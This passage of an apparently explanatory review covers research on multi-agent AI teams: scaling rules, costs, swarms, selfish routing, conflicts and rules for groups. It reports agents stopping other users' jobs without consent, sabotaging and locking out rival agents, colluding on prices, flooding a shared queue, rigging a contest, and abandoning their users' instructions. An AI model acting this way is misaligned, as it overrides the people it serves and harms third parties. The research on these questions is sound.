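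Nobody voted on the independent agents' answers or picked the best one, so their result is weak evidence of how nominal groups with a good selection rule would do.

### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a team would help. The best predictor was how well a single agent already did. In the statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

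where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 percent. Below that, teams should help. Above it, they should do harm, because there is less left to gain and coordination costs as much as before.

Kim and colleagues checked the rule on the software and command-line benchmarks, with eight models on each. In 15 of the 16 cases, it correctly predicted whether the best type of team would beat the single agent. They describe it as a practical rule for choosing an architecture rather than a universal law.

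Even as a practical rule, it has weak support. The 0.040 is not significantly different from zero, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 45 percent. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the 0.236 is also no longer significant after the preprint's own correction for related results, and that the 16 checks used only 20 tasks each.

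They also discuss how chance makes a team that makes no difference appear to help weak agents and hold back strong ones. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. On a sample of 20 tasks, either could easily score 40 or 60 percent by luck. If the single agent scores 60 percent, the team will usually seem to do harm, and if it scores 40 percent, the team will usually seem to help.

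Yang and Shi avoided this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks. They tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated conversations between customers and an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In each team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. The teams did worse than single agents in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, scoring 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on tokens, the teams at best matched the single agent, and they used 5.5 times as many tokens.

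These teams had a design fault, though. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run it on the full set of conversations. Their results are therefore good evidence that a weak single agent is not enough to make a team worthwhile, but poor evidence about well-built customer-service teams. Their estimates were also too imprecise to show whether the benefit of a team declines as ability rises.

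The kind of task may matter more than how well a single agent scores on it. Teams did best on financial analysis, which divides easily, and worst on Minecraft, which does not, but single agents also scored much lower on financial analysis than on Minecraft. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether the kind of task or the single-agent score explains the teams' results.

### What "error amplification" measures

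The preprint reports that independent agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, supposedly because an orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' token use, of how much extra work their failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers they gave. Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks on average and single agents on 53 percent, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often.

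In the preprint's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on performance, either alone or in combination with the number of tools. The published version reports a significant effect, but it depends on how well a single agent already performs. An orchestrator may well catch mistakes, but the comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 does not by itself show how much that improves the final result.

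The full statistical model explained a modest 37 percent of the variation in held-out scores. A version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination added about one percentage point. The full model was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five architectures for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice. That is useful to a developer whose tasks resemble the six benchmarks, but less so for a new kind of task.

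### Accuracy and cost

A second broad comparison had similar results. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used their new test framework, BenchAgent, to run six well-known team designs and a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. All seven used GPT-4.1, an older model, and each ran three times.

| Design | Correct | Tokens compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|
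| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 times |
| Single agent | 76.7% | |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 times |
| Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 times |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 times |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 times |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 times |

Only EvoAgent, which develops its own instructions for the agents, beat the single agent. About two thirds of its lead came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The three lowest-scoring designs used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they lost partly because they did less work. Fu and colleagues limited the number of steps in each agent run but did not give every design the same token budget.

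The totals again hide large differences between tasks. ChatEval scored 85 percent on an instruction-following test, compared with 63 percent for the single agent, but only 4 percent on competition mathematics, where the single agent scored 49. In one run on school mathematics, the group changed 36 correct first answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong ones to correct ones.

The ranking was different on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research tasks that require searching and reading files. Jarvis, which plans a task and hands its parts to specialised agents, scored 47 percent. The single agent scored 38 percent and used more tokens than Jarvis, and EvoAgent scored 36 percent. Each design ran only once on GAIA, so the smaller differences mean little.

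Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested two much newer models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on building 50 complete web applications from written descriptions. Each model worked either alone or as the leader of a team, with up to five other agents at once. The score is the share of an application's features that worked. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Score: alone, team | Cost per app: alone, team | Minutes: alone, team |
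|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, 84.9% | $1.22, $3.07 | 12, 12 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, 90.4% | $4.82, $8.54 | 38, 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, 91.2% | $4.08, $9.10 | 20, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, 93.2% | $23.77, $122 | 75, 174 |

Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant. It is also a counterexample to the 45 percent rule, since Sol alone scored 77.6 percent. A user who wanted better applications from Sol could instead have run a single agent at maximum effort, which scored higher than the medium-effort team but cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long.

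The choice of model mattered more than either. Opus at medium effort, working alone, scored 91.5 percent for $4.08. The only arrangement that scored higher cost thirty times as much.

Most of the extra cost came from reading. Each agent needs its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work, and the system sends both to the model again at every step. In the most expensive Opus teams, the leader's assistants read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million. The equal-budget ladder would leave out this cost because it counts only the tokens that agents write.

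The two leaders also divided the work differently. Sol's leader assigned the parts within minutes and the agents worked at the same time, so at maximum effort the team finished 1.4 times as fast as a single agent. Opus's leader usually began by writing rules for how the parts should fit together, then sent in builders and testers in waves. More of the work was therefore done in sequence, which by Amdahl's reasoning means a team can't save much time.

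### Swarms that share, and swarms that avoid sharing

Larger teams do best when members rarely depend on each other. In Anthropic's test, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, discussed their work in a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings. Running Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each assigned to a specific part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million.

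The swarm therefore seems to have found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of them were outside the core code, where the independent agents weren't allowed to look. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. Much of the swarm's success may have come from its freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find, which the independent agents could also have been given. The methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would have been better than choosing one.

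The members' ability also made a large difference. A swarm organised in the same way but running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

Writing a computer game is harder to divide, because a change to one part can break another. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build one. When an agent finished a change, it submitted a pull request, a proposal to add new code to the shared version. Larger swarms merged, or accepted, a smaller share of these proposals, and the share fell steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents running these models made 876 and 980 proposals and merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

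Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while its agents edited the same files. Keeping to separate files sensibly reduces the number of links, and human programmers do it too. But someone still has to make the separate parts work as one game, and none of the swarms built a good one. A high share of merged proposals therefore shows how smoothly a swarm works, but not what it can produce. Naming one agent as chief executive and telling the others to take orders from it made little difference.

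### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The strongest case for scale comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). The agents needed 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?"

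That is 880,000 hours of work by individual agents, or about a hundred years. One agent working through the same steps would not have finished within a human lifetime, so using many agents mattered even if it only added speed. Davenport objects to such swarms because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. That limit matters less for a mathematical proof than for most work, since a computer can check the proof however the agents found it.

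But we can't tell from OpenAI's success how much the size of the swarm contributed, because there was no smaller team to compare it with. Two hypothetical cases show how much that contribution could vary.

- Suppose that the agents were dividing up one long argument, and that 1 percent of the work had to be done in order. By Amdahl's law, 10,000 agents are then 99 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are 91 times as fast. A tenth of the swarm would have needed 96 hours instead of 88.
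- Suppose instead that the proof depended on one unlikely idea, which each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding independently. The chance that somebody finds it is then 63 percent with 10,000 agents but less than 10 percent with 1,000.

In the first case nine tenths of the agents were almost useless, and in the second the size of the swarm was decisive. It is also unclear from the result whether the agents needed to communicate, since 10,000 separate attempts might also have succeeded. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the central method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If the swarm began with a promising method, its success is weaker evidence that large numbers of agents can produce one.

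Smaller experiments do compare ways of organizing agents. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 difficult mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a system that worked in planned phases solved 78 percent. The researchers observed that a simple system tends to stick to one line of reasoning. If so, additional agents will mostly repeat the same attempt unless something makes them try different ones.

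### Do the returns diminish?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence. He reads the experiments as showing that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. As an example of more activity producing little extra work, he notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. He also says that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing problems could change his conclusion.

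Diminishing returns are compatible with the Navier–Stokes result. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10 chance of solving each of ten problems, a 1 in 100 chance of solving each of another ten, a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving each of ten more, and so on. Going from 10 independent agents to 100 then solves about ten more problems, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000. The first step takes 90 extra agents and the second takes 9,000, so the returns diminish severely. But the last ten problems may be the famous ones, and someone who cares mostly about those may be willing to pay for the extra agents.

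Speed and intelligence are also harder to separate than Naam's summary suggests. A search that would take one agent a century is, in practice, beyond that agent's ability. His argument is stronger for problems that today's models have no chance of solving, because no number of independent attempts will help.

Noah Smith republished the essay on his blog and wrote in his introduction that he was unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. In Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he also questioned whether safety debates should centre on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

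Other work bears on Naam's argument without replying to it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) expects agents trained for teamwork to replace teams that rely on clever instructions. If that happens, experiments on today's teams will underestimate later ones. He and colleagues trained groups to disclose their private facts, an early sign that such training can work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the speed of research in any field depends on both how much research effort is available and how much of it people or machines can use at once, and that technology may increase both.

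Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the opposing case. It estimates that the effort needed to improve AI software grows more slowly than the software improves. If so, AI systems that took over their own development could accelerate progress despite diminishing returns. Forethought names the fixed supply of computing power as a major obstacle, since it limits how many experiments can run at once. More agents would not remove that obstacle, because they would share the same computers.

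## When members want different things

A team that builds one application or proves one theorem has a single goal, but drivers on the same road, or researchers who share a computing budget, each have their own. Each can choose well for herself and still contribute to a result that they all dislike.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each starts with 1 point. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2.

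| A player's score | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| She defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each, though they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Neither has made a mistake, since neither could have done better by changing only her own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

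### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey longer, even though nobody has to use it. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* works through a common version of the example, in which 4,000 drivers travel between the same two towns.

Drivers can take either of two routes, each made up of a bridge and a motorway. A bridge takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it, and a motorway always takes 45 minutes. The first route starts with its bridge, and the second ends with its bridge. The drivers split evenly, with 2,000 on each route, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

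The government then builds a link from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. The link is free and takes no time to cross, so a driver can now use both bridges and avoid both motorways.

1. The first driver to try this needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes.
2. Others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a bridge takes 40 minutes, which is still less than the motorway's 45.
3. Everyone therefore crosses both bridges, and each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

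A driver who goes back to her old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the link, they would each save 15 minutes, but any one of them could then save another 25 by breaking the agreement.

A driver considers her own time but not the delay she causes others. When a bridge is full, one more driver spends 40 minutes on it and adds a hundredth of a minute to each of about 4,000 other journeys, which is another 40 minutes in total. Self-interest does less harm in a market, where a buyer has to pay for what she takes. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) note in *The Braess Paradox* that the paradox occurs only when drivers choose their own routes without cooperating.

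A planner could make the link slightly useful. If 500 drivers used it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average journey would take 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the drivers would have to take turns using it for all of them to benefit.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure the harm from such choices with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the 4,000 drivers, it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

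Roughgarden and Tardos (2002), in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with traffic. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and it takes exactly an hour. Moving 5 percent of the drivers to the first road would cut the average journey to a little over three minutes.

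Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, even with such steep delays, drivers who each pick their own fastest route never spend more total time travelling than twice as many drivers would if a planner chose their routes.

### Would more able members do better?

Greater ability would not help the 4,000 drivers. A driver with a better map would find the link sooner, but if everyone had that map, they would all end up with 80-minute journeys sooner.

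Something similar happened when Anthropic asked AI agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Agents that couldn't program would have done less damage. Anthropic presents the episode as a case of similar agents all making the same choice. It also resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that asks more often than the others may get more jobs through, but none of them gains when they all do it.

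AI agents can also crowd a resource because they reason badly about their own interests. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. When the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before, their journeys averaged 64 minutes. When they were also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this was not a Nash equilibrium. Groups of people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. The agents did not get stuck in the same way when the model reasoned before answering, so ability probably helps with this kind of failure.

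Two other studies report that more sophisticated agents overload scarce resources more often, but the evidence is weak. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents overloaded a shared resource 72.5 percent of the time when running larger models and 53.8 percent when running smaller ones. Mori and Johnson say they did not fully control for other differences between the runs. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used seven agents running very small models. Varied agents that could learn did worse than the simplest agents when the resource was scarce and better when it was plentiful. But the simplest agents already made requests at a rate that matched the resource's capacity, and the other agents did not know that capacity.

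### Agreements that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Six models played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, with instructions to maximise their own points. In games played only once, the recent models nearly always defected, but GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

The researchers then changed the rules in ways that should make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0 if everyone defects to 100 if everyone cooperates.

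| Added rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with long records of past behaviour | 23% |
| New partners each round, with shorter records | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator who can choose on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

A contract for the prisoner's dilemma could require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out. A player then gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so selfish players will cooperate.

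The models had to propose such contracts themselves and vote on them. GPT-4o was the most willing to cooperate without any agreement, but it earned the least of the six models under both contracts and mediation. So more capable agents may be quicker to exploit others when nothing prevents it, but also better at making agreements that remove the temptation. They still need someone to enforce those agreements. Talking may not be enough. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

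### One agent for everyone or one each

In real use, agents will often act for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this in 77 scenarios, 74 of which form a new benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared a coordinator, meaning a single agent that served all the users, with a team in which every user had her own agent. The agents in a team could send each other messages. There were four settings:

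- **Token budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue.** Four programmers each want a correction added to shared software before a deadline, but there is not enough time to test them all.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the clinic has to move routine patients to other times.
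- **Personal assistants.** People share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others pay less.

The table shows the results for the two Claude models in the first three settings. Scores are shares of the best achievable value, except in the clinic, where they are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

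| Setting | Opus 5: team, coordinator | Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
| Merge queue | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Clinic | 71%, 84% | 65%, 74% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in different ways. On the token budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, but a higher total would not help a researcher whose job had been stopped.

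In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or advice instead of an appointment. Personal assistants made changes that went against the particular request in 65 to 77 percent of team runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, they also made unsupported claims about a person. (An AI judge identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.)

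Some of these losses come from how information reaches the agents rather than from conflicting interests. A coordinator has no rival, but it also sees every request in one place. When clinic patients gave all their information in a single call, the teams built from three of the five models came within four points of the coordinator. When the information arrived over several calls, the same three teams fell 15 to 36 points behind. With the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the particular request, but it often ordered before the message arrived in its context.

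Several fixes worked well in one setting but not in another. In the token budget setting, the researchers added a leader and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, although each user still had her own agent. In the personal assistant setting, when only a leader could place the order, 47 percent of the Opus 5 runs that had failed now succeeded, but 46 percent succeeded when they were simply run again. When the agent had to read its messages before ordering, 73 percent succeeded.

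Written instructions had similarly mixed results. In the clinic, stricter rules about booking urgent patients helped raise the Opus 5 teams' score from 71 to 95 percent, above the ordinary coordinator's 84. House rules against overriding others and ordering too early also helped the personal assistants, but the Claude teams still scored well below the coordinator.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

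The users in *Worse Together* could usually compromise. Anthropic also tested a conflict with much less room for compromise. Three copies of the same model worked on a shared server, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times per model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions and agreed to a truce. They often apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to decide.

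Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. However, Anthropic found that cooperativeness did not rise together with skill in carrying out a task. Its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before they made peace. A capable agent that nearly always reconsiders can therefore still do serious damage first. A truce may also be easier among copies of one model than among agents from different companies.

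### Success at other people's expense

Outsiders sometimes benefit when a group fails to cooperate. Suppose three shops buy a product for 10 and sell it to 30 customers, who go to the cheapest shop. If all three charge 16, each shop has ten customers and earns 60. A shop that cuts its price to 15 gets all 30 customers and earns 150, until the others respond. Competition can push the price down towards 10, at which point the shops earn nothing and the customers save 180 in total. For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which keeping prices high counts as cooperation.

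Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market of this kind and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of prices to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic considers both collusion. The explicit agreement is the clearer case, because competition can also lead sellers with identical costs to charge the same price.

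The agents in the flooded queue therefore needed help to cooperate, while the sellers needed something to stop them from cooperating on prices. A benchmark that rewarded agents for cooperating with each other would give the sellers a high score.

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of their own users. In several of the Mythos 5 runs on the shared server, the agents settled their conflict with a contest over which language made the program perform best. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, Rust. The other two accepted defeat and stopped following their users' instructions, which ended the conflict but left those users without what they had asked for.

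## Rules, roles and checks that repair a group

The agents that flooded the job queue needed a rule about how often they could ask, not more ability. But the swarms that searched for security flaws did far better with a stronger model and the same organisation. When a group performs poorly, its designers therefore have to decide whether to change its members or the rules between them.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested both remedies on AI teams. An institution, in Han's sense, is a set of rules, fixed from outside the group, about

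- which members may see and report what,
- which reports count as evidence,
- how new evidence changes the group's shared record, and
- how the record looks to whoever makes the decision.

A hospital's rule that a second nurse must check every dose is an institution, but hiring a better nurse or asking the same nurse to check twice is not.

A group can fail at each of these points, so Han built separate tests for them. "Points" in the table are percentage points.

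| Where the group fails | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts do not reach the decision | Each agent sees only some of the clues | Small models with a routing rule scored 58 points above a much larger model without one |
| False or copied reports count as evidence | Several reports repeat one false cue | Small models with a rule for checking reports scored 68 points above the larger model |
| The record goes out of date, or members lie | Simulated agents can gain by lying | Auditing a tenth of the reports raised accuracy from 27 to 54 percent |
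| The record is hard to use | The same passages appear in two formats | Passages in order worked 7 points better than a network of linked facts |

In the first test, each of 16 cards held a clue about which of 12 answers was right, such as "not K or E". Agents copied out their cards, the system checked each copy against the card, and a final agent answered from the combined list. The small model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the large one had 70 billion. Each side called its model five times.

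Han also varied how many of the clues reached the list:

| Arrangement | Decisive clues covered | Runs in which the list settled the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 agents, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 agents, 4 different cards each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy depended on whether the list ruled out every wrong answer, which usually took only about three quarters of the clues. But three agents with two cards each can see at most 6 of the 16 cards. So the table shows the effect of reading enough cards as well as the effect of a routing rule.

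### Breaking the rule on purpose

A team with a new rule may improve just because it does more work. Han therefore kept each procedure but broke the signal it relied on, for example by making agents' credentials meaningless in a test where credentials decided who handled which evidence. The rule gets credit only for

gain with a working signal − gain with a broken signal.

If a credential rule adds 40 points when the credentials are true and 30 when they are meaningless, only 10 points come from knowing who the experts are.

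In one such test, a report was correctly formatted but misstated a clue. A rule that compared reports with the original cards scored 50 points higher than a rule that checked only the format. In the simulation of lying agents, penalties of any size had no effect when an audit could not tell a lie from the truth. That result follows from how the simulation works, but real organisations also sometimes set penalties for offences they cannot detect.

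The study has considerable limits. The main comparisons used 50 runs per task, some others used only 10, and the tasks with the largest gains were artificial. Han matched the number of calls to each model but not the tokens or the cost. The agents that lied were simple simulations, and when Han gave real language models the chance to misreport, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions.

A stronger model can also make a rule unnecessary. Han tested three larger models on keeping a record current, finding the right expert and judging strategic reports. The rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models will probably need such rules less. These tests did not include the split clues, though, and no model can reason from a clue it never receives.

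One way to choose a remedy is to give one member everything the group knows and see whether it succeeds. Agents in hidden-profile experiments succeed when they have all the facts, so their groups need better rules for sharing them. If the member still fails, sharing alone won't be enough, but a more capable member might be. The test does not work when there is too much for one member to read.

### Methods for human groups

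Psychologists and forecasters have developed procedures for several of the failures that people show in groups.

| Failure | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early speakers sway the rest | Independent answers first | Members commit to an answer before they hear others |
| High rank or a forceful manner counts for too much | Delphi method | Members answer anonymously over several rounds |
| Nobody questions the favourite option | Devil's advocate | One member has to argue against it |
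| Members do not know whom to ask | Assigned expert roles | Everyone knows who holds which information |

In the Delphi method, panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and then answer again. The result is a statistic, such as the median of the final answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review, found that in 12 studies Delphi panels did better than the pooled answers of people who had no contact with each other, while in 2 they did worse and in 2 they tied. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi panels did better in 5 studies, worse in 1 and tied in 2.

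The first result is fairly strong, because a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1 percent of the time if the methods were equally good. A split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22 percent of the time, so the evidence against ordinary discussion is weaker. The review also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, which suggests that using some structured procedure matters more than using this particular one.

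The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines independent answers with open discussion. As *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes it, members first give their own lowest, highest and best estimates. They then discuss and revise these estimates, and the organisers combine the revised figures. Members don't have to agree, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* contrasts this with methods that require a consensus. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also kept members' scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure.

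According to the horizon scan, IDEA groups did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that they also accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Its authors helped develop the protocol, so independent tests would be more convincing. Still, the order of the steps makes sense because discussion can add facts without erasing the independent answers.

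Devil's advocates are popular, but they help a group less than people who really disagree. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, conclude that dissent makes groups think more widely and decide better, even when the dissenter is wrong, but that it should be authentic. In one earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

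In Asch's experiment, the dissenter who chose an even worse line was following instructions, yet he freed many subjects from the majority because they thought he meant it. So dissent that only seems authentic may be enough to break a false consensus. Sincere dissent has a further advantage when it is based on a fact that the others don't know.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans based on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan. Both methods use staged dissent, so the study provides little evidence about how either compares with genuine dissent.

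A group can also assign expert roles so that members know who has access to which expertise. Research that Han cites found that groups coordinate better when members know this. If the four school governors knew that one of them had studied the truancy figures, they would have a reason to ask her about them and believe her answer. But the chair can assign such roles only if someone already knows roughly where the information is.

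### Leaders and roles in AI teams

The evidence on whether leaders help AI teams is mixed. In *Worse Together*, a leader with a clear rule about priorities helped some teams beat a single coordinator, but Anthropic's swarms gained little from having a chief executive. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) offers an explanation of when leaders help.

In Kwak's teams, agents first answered independently. A controller based on one of three theories of leadership then decided what they should do next:

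- The transactional leader accepted answers or sent them back for correction.
- The transformational leader set a shared goal and told agents to explore different approaches.
- The situational leader chose between exploring and concluding according to how much the agents disagreed.

With three models and four kinds of task, this gave 36 results. Only two were better than a vote on the first answers, both from Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms. In that setting, only the situational leader also improved on leaderless discussion, by 8 points.

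The reason is that a leader who reopens a question can repair a wrong majority but can also spoil a right one. Let a be the accuracy of the first vote, r the share of wrong votes that the leader repairs, and b the share of right votes that he spoils. The final accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r.

Suppose a leader repairs 30 percent of wrong votes and spoils 5 percent of right ones. If the first vote is right half the time, the leader raises accuracy from 50 to 62.5 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the leader lowers accuracy to 88.5 percent. Leaders should therefore help mainly when the first majority is unreliable. Kwak adds that the team must be able to find the right answer with direction, and must find it harder to do so without. Kwak presents this as a hypothesis because the positive evidence comes from one combination of model and task.

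Training may make leaders more useful. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), a team with a trained leader outperformed each of its agents, and the same team with an untrained leader, in nearly all categories. It did particularly well when few agents were right. The training also gave the leader new knowledge, so it partly changed a member of the group, but the study found that knowledge alone did not fully explain the gain.

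AI teams seldom produce a lasting leader on their own. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 149 runs in which agents often gave instructions to named teammates. Only five of those runs had one agent that gave most of the instructions throughout. One of these leaders divided the work and settled disputes for five hours, but its team finished fourth out of ten.

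Dochkina (2026) argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that agents should choose their own roles. In her best arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the earlier agents' output before picking a role or deciding not to take part. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, this arrangement scored 0.875, 14 percent higher than the 0.767 scored when a coordinator assigned the roles. In a smaller trial with another model, it scored 44 percent higher than when all the agents chose their roles at the same time.

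The gain may come from reading finished work rather than from the freedom to choose a role. Agents in the fixed order could read it, but those under the coordinator worked in parallel and could not. A fairer test would let agents with assigned roles read the same work. The tasks were also artificial, and an AI judge scored the results. Dochkina reports that weaker models do better with fixed roles, but this rests partly on a comparison in which Claude gained 3.5 percent from freedom and GLM-5 lost 9.6 percent. GLM-5 still did better with self-chosen roles in the fixed order than under a coordinator.

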